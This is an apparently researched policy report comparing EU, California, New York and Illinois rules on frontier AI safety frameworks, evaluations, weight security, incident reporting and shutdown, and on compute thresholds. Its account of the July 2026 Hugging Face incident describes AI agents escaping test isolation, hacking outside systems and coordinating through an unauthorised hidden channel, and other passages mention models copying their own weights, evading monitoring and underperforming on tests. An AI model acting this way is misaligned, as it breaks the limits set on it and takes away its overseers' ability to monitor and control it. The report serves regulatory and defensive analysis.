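Most of the Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but law firms disagree about when the framework requirement begins. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) and Wilson Sonsini say it begins in 2028, along with the audit requirement, whereas DLA Piper says only the audit requirement is delayed. The difference should matter little in practice, because California already requires a framework from the same developers.

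### One set of tests, several documents

Anthropic was the first major developer to set out its plans for complying with SB 53, on 19 December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Its Frontier Compliance Framework covers cyber offence, sabotage by AI, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It defines capability tiers for these risks and describes the company's safeguards, how it protects model weights and how it responds to incidents. Anthropic says much of this developed from practices it had followed for years under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which remains separate and voluntary.

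Developers have good reasons to keep their own safety policies separate from their SB 53 frameworks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as existential threats, while SB 53's threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Anthropic also issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026. If the policy were its SB 53 framework, Anthropic would have had to publish a justification for each material change within 30 days, and every voluntary goal in the policy might have become a legal commitment.

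Anthropic intends its compliance framework to serve other laws as well as SB 53. The EU Code requires signatories to assess harmful manipulation, but Anthropic's announcement of the framework does not list it among the risks covered. A developer using the framework as a model for both California and the EU would have to add that assessment.

OpenAI's document, published on 28 May (OpenAI, 2026), is a clearer example of combined work because it is both the company's SB 53 framework and the public summary of its EU framework. It uses three tiers for cyber offence, for weapons and for loss of control. Manipulation is again the weak point. OpenAI calls its approach to this risk exploratory and suggests that monitoring after release may address it better than evaluations beforehand. That may be right for safety, but the Code requires measurable tiers for all four of its main risks. The public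 summary gives none for manipulation, though the version sent to the AI Office may be fuller.

The table shows how far the same work can serve a large developer whose model is above both thresholds.

| Work | EU Code | SB 53 | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Full text to the AI Office, public summary where needed to limit risk | Published, with limited redactions | Published |
| Tests for weapons, cyber and loss of control | Required | Can support the required risk assessments | Can support the required risk assessments |
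| Tests for manipulation | Required | Not specifically required | Not specifically required |
| Outside evaluators | Required, with exceptions | Developer reports how far it used them | Closely follows California |
| Release document | Detailed Model Report to the AI Office | Public transparency report | Public transparency report |
| Internal use | Described in the Model Report | Separate summaries, usually every three months | Separate regular summaries |
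| Yearly independent audit | No fixed requirement | No | From 2028 |

The developer can therefore use the same tests and most of the same framework across the laws. It writes the Model Report first, because that is the most detailed document, and draws the public summaries from it. The developer still has to check each document against the definitions in the law that requires it. The internal-use summaries and the Illinois audit need separate work.

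### A schedule counted back from release

Suppose training of M1, the 70-billion-parameter model from earlier sections, stops at 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Its successor will then be the developer's first model above the EU threshold. Pre-training the successor takes 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, or about 10 weeks on 10,000 H100 chips at 40% utilisation. Post-training in the same proportions as in M1's original plan would take roughly 12 more weeks.

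| Weeks before release | Step | Basis for the timing |
|---|---|---|
| 44 to 38 | Write risk scenarios and design evaluations | Illustrative |
| 38 to 30 | Run the evaluations on M1 and repair them | Illustrative |
| 36 | Approve the successor's training budget | Illustrative |
| 34 | Notify the Commission | AI Act, two weeks after approval |
| 30 | Approve the framework and start pre-training | Code, four weeks after notice |
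| 29 | Give the AI Office the framework | Code, five business days |
| 26 | Model passes 10^25 FLOP | Calculated |
| 30 to 8 | Run short tests throughout training | Code, at points the developer chooses |
| 20 to 16 | Hold a public call for outside evaluators | Code's example, 20 business days |
| 16 to 8 | Agree contracts and let evaluators practise on M1 | Illustrative |
| 8 to 4 | Run full internal and outside evaluations | Code's example, at least 20 business days |
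| 4 to 2 | Improve safeguards and test again | Illustrative |
| 2 to 0 | Decide and finish the Model Report | Illustrative |
| 0 | Release the model and deliver the report | Code |

For a release on 4 October 2027, this work would begin on 30 November 2026 and the framework would be due on 8 March 2027. The requirement to approve the framework two weeks before release has no effect here, because the notice makes it due 28 weeks before that deadline. If the successor's training compute were above 10^26 operations, a large developer would also need its SB 53 framework ready at about the start of training and its transparency report ready on release day.

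METR's template calls for short tests at every doubling of effective compute, which also accounts for better training methods. If only operations are counted, the successor would reach 3, 6, 12 and 24 × 10^24 FLOP after about 9, 18, 35 and 70 days of pre-training. It would pass the legal threshold after about 29 days, less than a week before the test at day 35. The next test would come five weeks later, at the end of the run, so adding one halfway through that gap would be sensible. The template also calls for tests after each stage of post-training, and before the model gets new tools or more teams get access to it.

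The schedule is tightest in the last eight weeks before release. The developer has to stop training the model before full evaluation begins, because further reinforcement learning could make the results out of date. Two weeks might be enough to improve a filter on the model's answers, but not to retrain the model. A developer that announces its release date before week 4 is assuming that the evaluations will find nothing serious.

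### What a smaller model can and cannot show

M1 is below the EU threshold, so Article 55 doesn't require the developer to evaluate it for systemic risks. Evaluating it anyway gives the developer a baseline for judging its successor. Suppose saved versions of M1 solve 10%, 14% and 18% of a set of hacking tasks at about 2, 4 and 8 × 10^24 FLOP. Each doubling adds four percentage points, so the trend predicts about 27% for the finished successor at 3.9 × 10^25. If the successor instead scores 45%, the developer can see that the result is well above the trend and needs investigating.

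The trial also exposes problems with equipment, staffing and access. The team may find that its test environment crashes during long tasks, that nobody kept a version of the model without safeguards, or that it has no human experts whose scores it can compare with the model's. Outside evaluators may find that they lack the access they need. Each of these problems could take weeks to fix, and the team can fix them without the larger model.

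M1's results can't establish that the successor is safe. Abilities can appear suddenly as models grow, as arithmetic did in GPT-3, and a straight line through three scores will not predict this. The successor will also have had reinforcement learning that M1 never received, so the two models differ in more than compute. Low scores are especially easy to misread. If M1 fails all 40 of the hardest tasks, its true success rate could still be above zero, since a model with a 5% success rate would fail all 40 about one time in eight. Including easier tasks helps, because the developer can see progress on them before the model solves any of the hard ones.

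The Code's exemptions reflect the same limit. A developer can rely on a reference model's earlier assessment instead of testing a new model only if the new model is no more capable. It may reuse any parts of the earlier assessment that are still appropriate, such as risk scenarios and test designs.

A team also can't design all of its tests far in advance. Anthropic writes in its scaling policy that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a risk threshold. Tasks that challenge M1 at week 38 may be too easy for its successor at week 8, so the developer should reserve some of its evaluation budget for harder tasks designed during training.

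## Security, incident reporting and shutdown

The schedule in the previous section leaves eight weeks between the notice to the European Commission and the point where the model passes 10^25 FLOP. A developer can write a policy or close old user accounts in that time, but cannot rebuild a data centre's network or replace its chips. It may have to do both if it ignored security when it built the cluster.

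### Why security takes longest

Access to the weights is the easiest thing to change, but only while there are few copies. Researchers tend to copy a checkpoint to whichever machine is free, and after a year nobody may know where all the copies are. The EU Code's security commitments, as reproduced by Future of Life Institute, include a secure register of every device and location that stores unreleased weights, with an alert if someone copies them to a machine the company doesn't manage. The developer must also authorise each person and program with access, and review those authorisations at least every six months.

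Limiting outgoing traffic can slow the theft of a model's weights. The weights of M1, the 70-billion-parameter model from earlier sections, take up 140 gigabytes. An intruder could copy them in about 19 minutes at 1 gigabit per second. If the developer limited outgoing traffic to 1 megabit per second, copying them would take 13 days, and a security team would have a fair chance of noticing. Ordinary use could continue, since 10,000 tokens of text per second need only about a third of a megabit. But the limit works only if all traffic from the machines holding the weights leaves through a few controlled points. Networks are harder to separate once people depend on them. If those machines share a network with test environments, office computers and the internet, engineers have to move jobs and storage while training continues.

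The Code calls for encryption keys to be kept on a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip inside the computer. Where appropriate, it also calls for confidential computing, in which the processor shields data from the machine's other software while working on it. A software update can't add either protection to machines that lack the right chips. A developer may use a different measure that achieves the same objective, but has to justify it in the Model Report.

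### The Security Goal and SB 53

Signatories of the Code choose their protections to meet a Security Goal, which states the attackers they intend to keep out. The goal must cover insiders and outside groups that don't work for a state. The Code describes such an outside group as roughly equal to ten experienced security professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million, with their own attack infrastructure but no existing access to the company. It counts AI models as possible insiders, including a model that copies out its own weights. A developer has to add foreign intelligence services only if it expects them to attack, though developers of leading models should probably expect this.

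The security commitment does not apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights are public, presumably because a thief could download the better model instead. M1 would probably qualify for this exemption in late 2026, even at 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP, but its successor might not. If the developer plans to train both on the same cluster, the exemption makes little difference, because the protections must be in place before the successor needs them. The Code does let developers add protections in stages as a model becomes more capable.

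California's SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to describe in its safety framework how it secures unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by staff or outsiders. The law sets no minimum level of security, and the developer may redact details to protect its cybersecurity. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires large developers to describe "in detail" how they handle weight security. California only requires them to describe how they approach it, so a framework meant for both states should follow New York's wording.

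### What counts as an incident, and how fast to report it

California, New York and Illinois use the same definition of a "critical safety incident". It covers four events:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
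- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, unless it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour

The Code covers a wider range of harm and sets four deadlines for the first report:

| Deadline under the Code | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 days | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
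| 5 days | Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of weights |
| 10 days | Death of a person |
| 15 days | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights |

A cyberattack has a shorter deadline than a death, perhaps because an attack may still be spreading while the developer writes its report.

| | EU Code | California | New York | Illinois |
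|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General |
| Usual deadline | 2 to 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| When the time starts | Developer becomes aware that its model was involved | Developer discovers the incident | Developer determines that an incident occurred, or has facts that support a reasonable belief | Developer has facts that support a reasonable belief |
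| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | No separate deadline | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority |
| Later reports | At least every four weeks, then a final report within 60 days of resolution | Optional amendment | Optional amendment | Optional amendment |

*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) confirms that the amendment Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026 kept New York's 72-hour deadline. The Illinois entries come from a version of the bill that predates the final act, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. A statement by the law's sponsor, published by Illinois Senate Democrats, gives the same two deadlines.

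Under the state definition, if a criminal group steals a frontier model's weights and nobody is hurt, the developer does not have to report the theft to any of the three states. The Code requires developers to report a serious theft within five days. Lawmakers have considered wider state definitions. According to AGORA's copy, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed, would have counted theft, accidental release or escape of the weights if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. According to Mondaq, New York's act also included unauthorised access to weights before it was amended.

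California law itself defines the term in two ways. Its whistleblower chapter, reproduced by FindLaw, also includes theft of model weights that leads only to property damage. This wider definition appears to affect employee protections but not what the developer must report.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was internally testing the hacking abilities of several models with reduced safeguards. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that an internal research model, comparable in scale to its GPT-5.6 Sol, was mainly responsible.

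The behaviour had emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months before the break-in, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, an article on the company's technical report. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments.

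The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that, after an internal investigation, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials (access keys or passwords) and learned that it had already done so. Hugging Face had therefore acted against the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its models were involved.

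OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on 21 July. Early in its response, it began working with outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check its understanding of what the models had done. It also asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study the agents' behaviour, but only from 7 to 13 July, as Fortune (2026) reported in August. They found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Because the study covered only those dates, it can't show how the earlier warnings went unheeded, so OpenAI's own report is the main evidence on that.

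### What each duty would have required

The Code would have set the clearest reporting requirements if it covered the model. A cyberattack on another company's systems falls under its five-day deadline, so a first report would have been due by 25 July. The report would have had to describe the chain of events, the harm and OpenAI's response. OpenAI would probably have had to include the earlier escapes in a later report, because the Code requires developers to report relevant patterns, such as near misses. OpenAI has signed the Code, but lawyers disagree about whether the EU rules apply to a model that a company only tests internally. The Commission also could not impose fines until 2 August.

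California's law was in force in July, but the research model may not have passed 10^26 operations. Even if it had, the incident wouldn't clearly have been reportable. The published accounts mention no deaths or injuries, and nothing suggests damage of more than $1 billion, so deception is the only remaining ground on which it might have been reportable.

According to an earlier Fortune (2026) article, OpenAI said its models had no malicious intent and acted "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem". Hugging Face's own analysis similarly described an agent that explored cautiously and wasn't trying to break things. But the legal test concerns the techniques a model uses, whether or not it acts with malice. The agents communicated through unauthorised channels, including what Fortune calls a secret messaging board, and a regulator could call that deceptive. OpenAI could answer that the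 agents used an unmonitored channel and never misled anyone. Neither reading is obviously wrong on the public evidence.

The exception for evaluations seems less useful to OpenAI, because it had designed the tests to bring out hacking ability, not evasion of its own controls. The regulator would also have to show materially increased catastrophic risk. An attack by hundreds of agents without human direction is evidence of that, but the risk must be of harm on the scale the law calls catastrophic. A cautious developer would have reported the incident, but California might have struggled to prove that the law required a report.

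| Rule | First report due, counting from 20 July | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | 25 July | Whether the rules cover a model used only for internal tests |
| California | 4 August | Whether the agents' conduct met the deception test, and whether the model was a frontier model |
| New York | 23 July | Same as California, and the law starts in 2027 |
| Illinois | 23 July | Same as California, and the law starts in 2027 |

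OpenAI made its public statement before any of these deadlines, but it does not replace a report to the right authority. Under New York's wording, the deadlines could also have started before 20 July if someone in the internal investigation already had enough facts to suspect the company's agents.

None of these provisions requires the developer to warn the company under attack, though other laws or a contract may. A response plan based only on the AI rules would therefore omit a warning to the people who most need it.

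### What "discovery" requires

California doesn't define "discovering" an incident. A developer that monitors its models poorly will discover and report fewer incidents, at least until an outsider tells it what happened. The Code partly addresses this by requiring signatories to look for incidents in places such as police reports, social media and incident databases. It also notes that the relevant information may be lost or overwritten by the time a developer learns of a serious incident.

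The logs need to link each outgoing connection to a job, a model version and the credentials it used. Then, when another company reports an attack, the developer can check within hours whether one of its agents was responsible. The logs should be on a system that the models can't reach, since OpenAI's agents compromised part of the infrastructure they ran on. The developer also has to keep the logs long enough, because an investigator starting on 20 July with only 30 days of logs would have found nothing from May.

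Developers also need people to read security alerts, including at night and on weekends. The Code calls for intrusion detection on all networks and devices, and for a security team that responds to alerts. The attack on Hugging Face began on a Saturday, and a 72-hour deadline that starts on Friday evening ends on Monday evening. Covering one post around the clock takes at least five full-time employees, because a week has 168 hours and each employee works about 40. A small company could pay an outside firm to monitor alerts at night, provided that the firm can reach someone at the company. New York requires large developers to register three contacts for official inquiries, who could also share the job of filing reports.

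Escalation is hardest during a hacking test, because a successful attack looks like a good result. Evaluators should have a written list of the systems the model may attack. If the model reaches any other system, whoever notices should call the duty security officer within an hour, without first deciding whether the event meets a legal definition. The officer records the time, preserves the logs and brings in a lawyer. OpenAI's technical report says that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. Developers should run the same monitoring on internal tests, even when they have removed the model's refusals.

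The first report to a state can be short, giving the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a brief statement and whether the incident involved internal use. The developer can amend the report later, and all three states exempt these reports from their public-records laws, so a developer that is still unsure on the second day has little reason to wait. The Code requires more in the first report but lets the developer record what it doesn't yet know.

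OpenAI's plan after the incident includes network and access protections across its research systems, better monitoring and a centralised response process. These are sensible changes, but OpenAI has to make them on infrastructure that its researchers already use every day.

### What a shutdown capability needs

Under the Code, a developer that finds a model's risks unacceptable must restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, and the Commission can now also order a recall. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they respond to incidents. It doesn't mention shutdown, though California's November 2026 proposals address it.

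A developer can't stop a model without knowing where it is. The version registry lists which versions exist, and the register of weights lists where the copies are, including backups and copies held by cloud companies or outside evaluators. The developer also needs a live list of running agents, the jobs they have started and the credentials they hold. Credentials are easy to forget, and stopping the Hugging Face agents would not by itself have cancelled the access they had gained.

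| Action | What it stops | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| End the job | The agents in that job | Other jobs that the agents started |
| Cut the network connection | New contact with outside systems | Programs or copies already outside |
| Revoke credentials | Access through the listed accounts | Access through accounts nobody has listed |
| Stop serving the model | Use by customers and staff | Copies that partners run themselves |
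| Delete the weights | Future use of those copies | Backups missing from the register, and any public copies |

The duty officer needs authority to take the first three steps alone, at any hour. Withdrawing a product that hospitals or banks rely on is a bigger decision, but the developer should still name the person who makes it and a deputy. Keeping an older model ready to take over makes that decision much easier. Contracts with cloud companies should require them to act on the duty officer's instruction, and restarting the model should need approval from someone outside the team that wants to restart it.

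The developer then has to practise the shutdown. A drill might start 1,200 harmless test agents across the cluster and measure how long it takes to stop them all. A procedure that stops 99% of them leaves 12 running. Drills also reveal jobs that restart automatically after a failure, which is normally useful but a problem during a shutdown. Staff should copy the logs before they wipe any machine, because the Code requires the developer to analyse the incident's cause and keep the information gathered for five years.

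A developer cannot recall weights that it has published or that a thief has copied to machines outside its control. The Code's security commitment ends once the weights are available for download, since there is nothing left to protect. Developers that want to release open weights can first offer the model through an API for a few months, which the Code lists as an example of a safety measure. If a serious problem appears during that time, they can still turn the model off.

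## Powerful models below the threshold, and other ways to draw the line

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Some took far less, and some of the models below the line advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, according to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, gave the same information that day in a reply to a proposal from OpenAI, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports.

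If this is right, some of the world's most capable models are not "frontier models" under California's SB 53, and the law would not require Anthropic to publish a transparency report when it released one of them. Anthropic may publish the same information anyway, but a less careful developer could choose not to.

McCandlish did not name the models, give their totals or explain how he counted. The counting method could change whether a model crosses the threshold. A model that took 7 × 10^25 FLOP to pre-train is below the threshold if its developer counts only pre-training. If post-training added another 63%, as in the plan for M1, the total under SB 53 would be 1.1 × 10^26, which is above the threshold.

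The disclosure is also hard to reconcile with David Sacks's claim, made four days earlier, that leading models take about 10^27 FLOP. Both could be true if Anthropic's competitors use ten times as much compute for similar results. McCandlish believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than they do, but he concedes it cannot see their data. Sacks's figure may also be too high, since McCandlish says outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind Claude. Neither man has published numbers that anyone can check. McCandlish can consult the records of the models he describes, so he is the better source on Claude. A developer that tells the European Commission its model used only 1% of the leaders' compute would need stronger evidence than Sacks's figure.

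Anthropic has an interest in looking efficient, especially as a newly listed company. But McCandlish used the disclosure to argue for a threshold of 10^25, which he said might affect Anthropic more than most other developers.

### California's November report

About two weeks earlier, California had proposed a major revision of its AI safety rules in a report titled *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. The report is dated 16 November, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, and Governor Newsom presented it on 18 November. The state's Government Operations Agency wrote it in consultation with the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts.

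*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommends that the state set baseline safety standards, require independent testing throughout training and deployment, and gain the power to order an emergency shutdown. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. These measures would be binding only if the legislature, which returns on 7 December, enacts them.

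The announced recommendations do not include a new compute threshold, and they leave some doubt about who would have the new duties. The announcement refers to standards for "all AI companies", while UA.News describes duties for major developers of advanced models. Wiblin, in the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, says the duties would apply to large frontier companies. If legislators keep SB 53's definitions, even the strictest new rules would apply only to developers that train a model using more than 10^26 operations.

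The announcement cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and attacked outside platforms. Wiblin explains that the recommendations would require companies to report any loss of control, whether or not anyone was hurt. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports that the new deadline for reporting critical incidents is 48 hours, down from 15 days.

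These changes would address only one of two competing explanations for why SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face attack. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state found the attack did not meet the law's reporting threshold. In a post reported by IT之家, McCandlish blames the law's reliance on a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP. *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (Jefferson Public Radio, 2026) points instead to the high bar for harm in the definition of a reportable incident.

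The second explanation has better support. McCandlish would need to know the training compute of OpenAI's model, and he says Anthropic has no such data about other developers. SB 53's author, Scott Wiener, told Pho that Newsom should have accepted the earlier SB 1047. SB 1047 also had a 10^26 threshold, plus a cost condition, so it would have excluded the same model if compute had been the problem, but it defined an incident more broadly.

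Changing only the definition of harm would still leave a gap. SB 53's definition of loss of control covers only *frontier models*, so an escape by a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations would not count, even if its developer had larger models and billions in revenue. Legislators could close this gap by making frontier developers report incidents involving any of their models. Other laws may already apply to models below the threshold. In the week of the report, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over attacks by its agents, presumably on grounds other than SB 53.

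A change is unlikely to come quickly. Wiblin notes that a law California passes in 2027 would take effect in January 2028, unless legislators pass it by a two-thirds majority as an urgency measure or the governor calls a special session. An early version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust its coverage by regulation, but legislators replaced that power with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology.

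### Better algorithms

McCandlish attributes much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms, including changes to a model's architecture or training method that produce the same ability with less compute. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, based on more than 200 language model results on two standard collections of text. That is nearly a threefold gain in efficiency each year, with a margin of error from about 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold.

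Suppose a model with a dangerous hacking ability takes 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP to train at the end of 2026. With a threefold gain each year, the compute needed for the same ability would fall as follows:

| End of year | Compute needed | Above 10^26 | Above 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| 2027 | 5 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
| 2028 | 1.7 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
| 2029 | 5.6 × 10^24 | No | No |

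The training compute needed for the ability would drop below California's threshold in about four and a half months and below the EU's in about two and a half years.

It could happen sooner. *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that in November METR found Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. If algorithms improved at twice the old pace, a threefold yearly gain would become ninefold, and the model in the table would need only 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2027. This is only an illustration, because Anthropic removed the details of what is driving the speedup from the published report. McCandlish expects that progress may accelerate further as AI does more of the research into algorithms, even if training runs do not grow much.

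Developers would adopt better algorithms even without a compute threshold, because they want to spend less on training. Regulators can respond by lowering the threshold, but they have to decide what it is for. To keep covering a fixed level of ability, they would have to cut it from 10^26 to about 1.1 × 10^25 over two years. To keep covering only the largest runs, whose compute Heim and Koessler say grows about fourfold a year, they would have to raise it to 1.6 × 10^27 over the same two years. A single threshold can't serve both purposes, since these figures differ by a factor of 144.

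### Distillation

Distillation gives a small student model abilities that would otherwise take much more compute. Developers have a good commercial reason to use it, because small models are cheaper to run. A developer could also use it to get around the law, for example by training a teacher with 2 × 10^26 operations, keeping it inside the company, and selling a student with a total of 3 × 10^25.

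Under SB 53, training the teacher makes the company a frontier developer. But a developer must publish a transparency report only when it deploys a frontier model, so the company may not have to publish one for either model. If the company is large, its safety framework and its reports on internal use must still cover the teacher. In the EU, the full duties apply to the student because it is above 10^25 FLOP, but lawyers disagree about whether they also apply to the teacher.

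A rule against deliberate evasion would be hard to enforce, because the developer can always say that it wanted a cheaper product. Counting the teacher's training compute, as Casper and colleagues recommend, would make motive irrelevant. But it would also put a tiny student in the same class as its teacher, even if the student can do very little. A better rule might require developers to test a student for the dangerous abilities its teacher has. This would work when a company distils its own model, but a developer that buys outputs through another company's API usually doesn't know the teacher's training compute or its full test results.

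### More computation when the model runs

A developer can also improve a model's performance after training by letting it work longer, make more attempts or divide a task among several copies. None of this changes the parameters, so the training compute stays the same.

Suppose M1, with its 70 billion parameters, solves a difficult hacking task once in every 200 attempts. In 1,000 independent attempts, it has a better than 99% chance of succeeding at least once. At 50,000 tokens per attempt, this takes about 7 × 10^18 operations, less than a millionth of its training compute. One H100 could do the work in 13 hours at 15% utilisation, for about $24 at Heim and Koessler's rental price. Repeated sampling works well for hacking because the attacker can easily tell which attempt succeeded, but it is much less useful for designing a weapon, where checking each answer could take months in a laboratory.

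Giving a model more computation when it is used is also ordinary engineering, and the user often decides how much to buy. A training threshold can't account for this, but evaluators can if they give the model as much computation as a realistic attacker would have. Regulators could also require developers to repeat their tests when they give a released model much more computation for each task. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* likewise treats this added computation as one way to raise a model's capabilities without crossing a training threshold.

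### Training spread over many sites

Developers normally train a large model on chips connected by very fast links, because the chips must exchange results after every step. *DiLoCo* (Douillard et al., 2023) describes a method that needs far less communication. Each group of machines trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps, and the groups then share and average their changes. In tests on small language models, eight groups matched the results of ordinary training while communicating 500 times less.

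In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used a related method to train a 10-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, with machines on three continents. That took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the EU's systemic-risk threshold. Companies with fast links between their own sites can train much larger models this way. Google trained Gemini Ultra across several data centres.

The EU and California both count a training run's full compute, even when the run is split across several sites. Five sites that each perform 2.5 × 10^25 operations on one model bring its total to 1.25 × 10^26. Splitting the run does make the total harder for an outsider to check, because each cloud provider sees only a fifth of the work.

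Rules based on cluster size are more vulnerable to developers spreading chips across several sites. Executive Order 14110 required owners to report clusters with a capacity of 10^20 operations per second in a single data centre, which is about 101,000 H100s. Ten sites with 20,000 H100s each would all have been exempt, although together they could perform 10^26 operations in about 15 days at 40% utilisation. A developer might use several sites because no single location has enough electricity, or to avoid reporting. Regulators do not need to know the reason if they require the developer to declare the combined total and each cloud provider to record which customer used its chips.

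### Models that the frontier has left behind

A fixed threshold also covers more and more models that are far behind the most advanced ones. In 2023, a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP was among the best. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models would pass each threshold by projecting how much compute developers would have and how they would divide it between large and small training runs. Their 90% ranges for the end of 2028 were 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10^26 FLOP. They also expected the number of newly covered models to rise each year.

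McCandlish's disclosure makes these counts less certain. AI companies usually keep their training compute secret, so researchers have to estimate it from outside, and there is no reliable public count of models above 10^26 today. If researchers overestimate the compute of other companies' models, as they apparently did with Claude, the true counts are lower.

Covering too many models wastes developers' money and regulators' time. The AI Office can read a dozen Model Reports closely, but probably not 200. The EU lets a developer argue that its model is far less capable than the leading ones. SB 53 has no such procedure, so a model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 operations remains a frontier model until the legislature changes the definition.

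Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold that moves with the frontier and covers any model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Under that rule, their median forecast was a steady 14 to 16 newly covered models each year through 2028. But regulators would need to know how much compute the largest run used, which companies keep secret, and a developer could gain or lose duties because of a competitor's training run. The rule would also miss developers that use compute efficiently. If the largest run took 2 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would be 2 × 10^26, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models would be below it.

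### Measuring ability directly

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, recently proposed that the industry agree on a limit for pre-training loss, the prediction error that remains after pre-training. He suggested it as a speed limit to guard against unmonitored recursive self-improvement. Loss has a clear advantage over compute for selecting models because it reflects improvements in pre-training algorithms as well as the size of the run. Developers can also forecast it fairly well from smaller runs.

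Kaplan replied that reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model without changing its pre-training loss. His evidence includes Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. IT之家 gives these figures for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
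| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A minimum loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, even though o3 scores 12 points higher. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical pre-training losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

Kaplan also argues that a loss limit would be easier to manipulate and could push developers to rely more on reinforcement learning. Badly designed rewards in that training may teach a model to chase scores or behave in other unwanted ways. More pre-training does not obviously make a model behave worse. Anthropic's automated misalignment score fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for the larger Fable 5.2. Kaplan cautions that models are also getting better at recognising when they are being tested, which makes such scores harder to interpret.

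His argument is convincing against using pre-training loss as the only limit, but weaker against a compute threshold, because SB 53 and the EU both count the compute used for reinforcement learning. A compute threshold would still miss a short, efficient round of reinforcement learning that produced a large gain in capability.

Kaplan would rather use several measures, including capability benchmarks after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and outside auditors working inside the companies. He would also track how much AI speeds up research, and delay internal use of a new model before it helps build its successor.

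A benchmark score for the finished model reflects better algorithms, distillation and reinforcement learning. It can also reflect extra computation when the model is used, if the evaluators provide it. But a developer can only guess at a score before training ends, whereas it can forecast its compute a year ahead. Testing also takes time, and the EU's Code treats four weeks as suitable for many evaluations. If a high score brings expensive duties, the developer also has a reason to put little effort into testing or to train the model to underperform.

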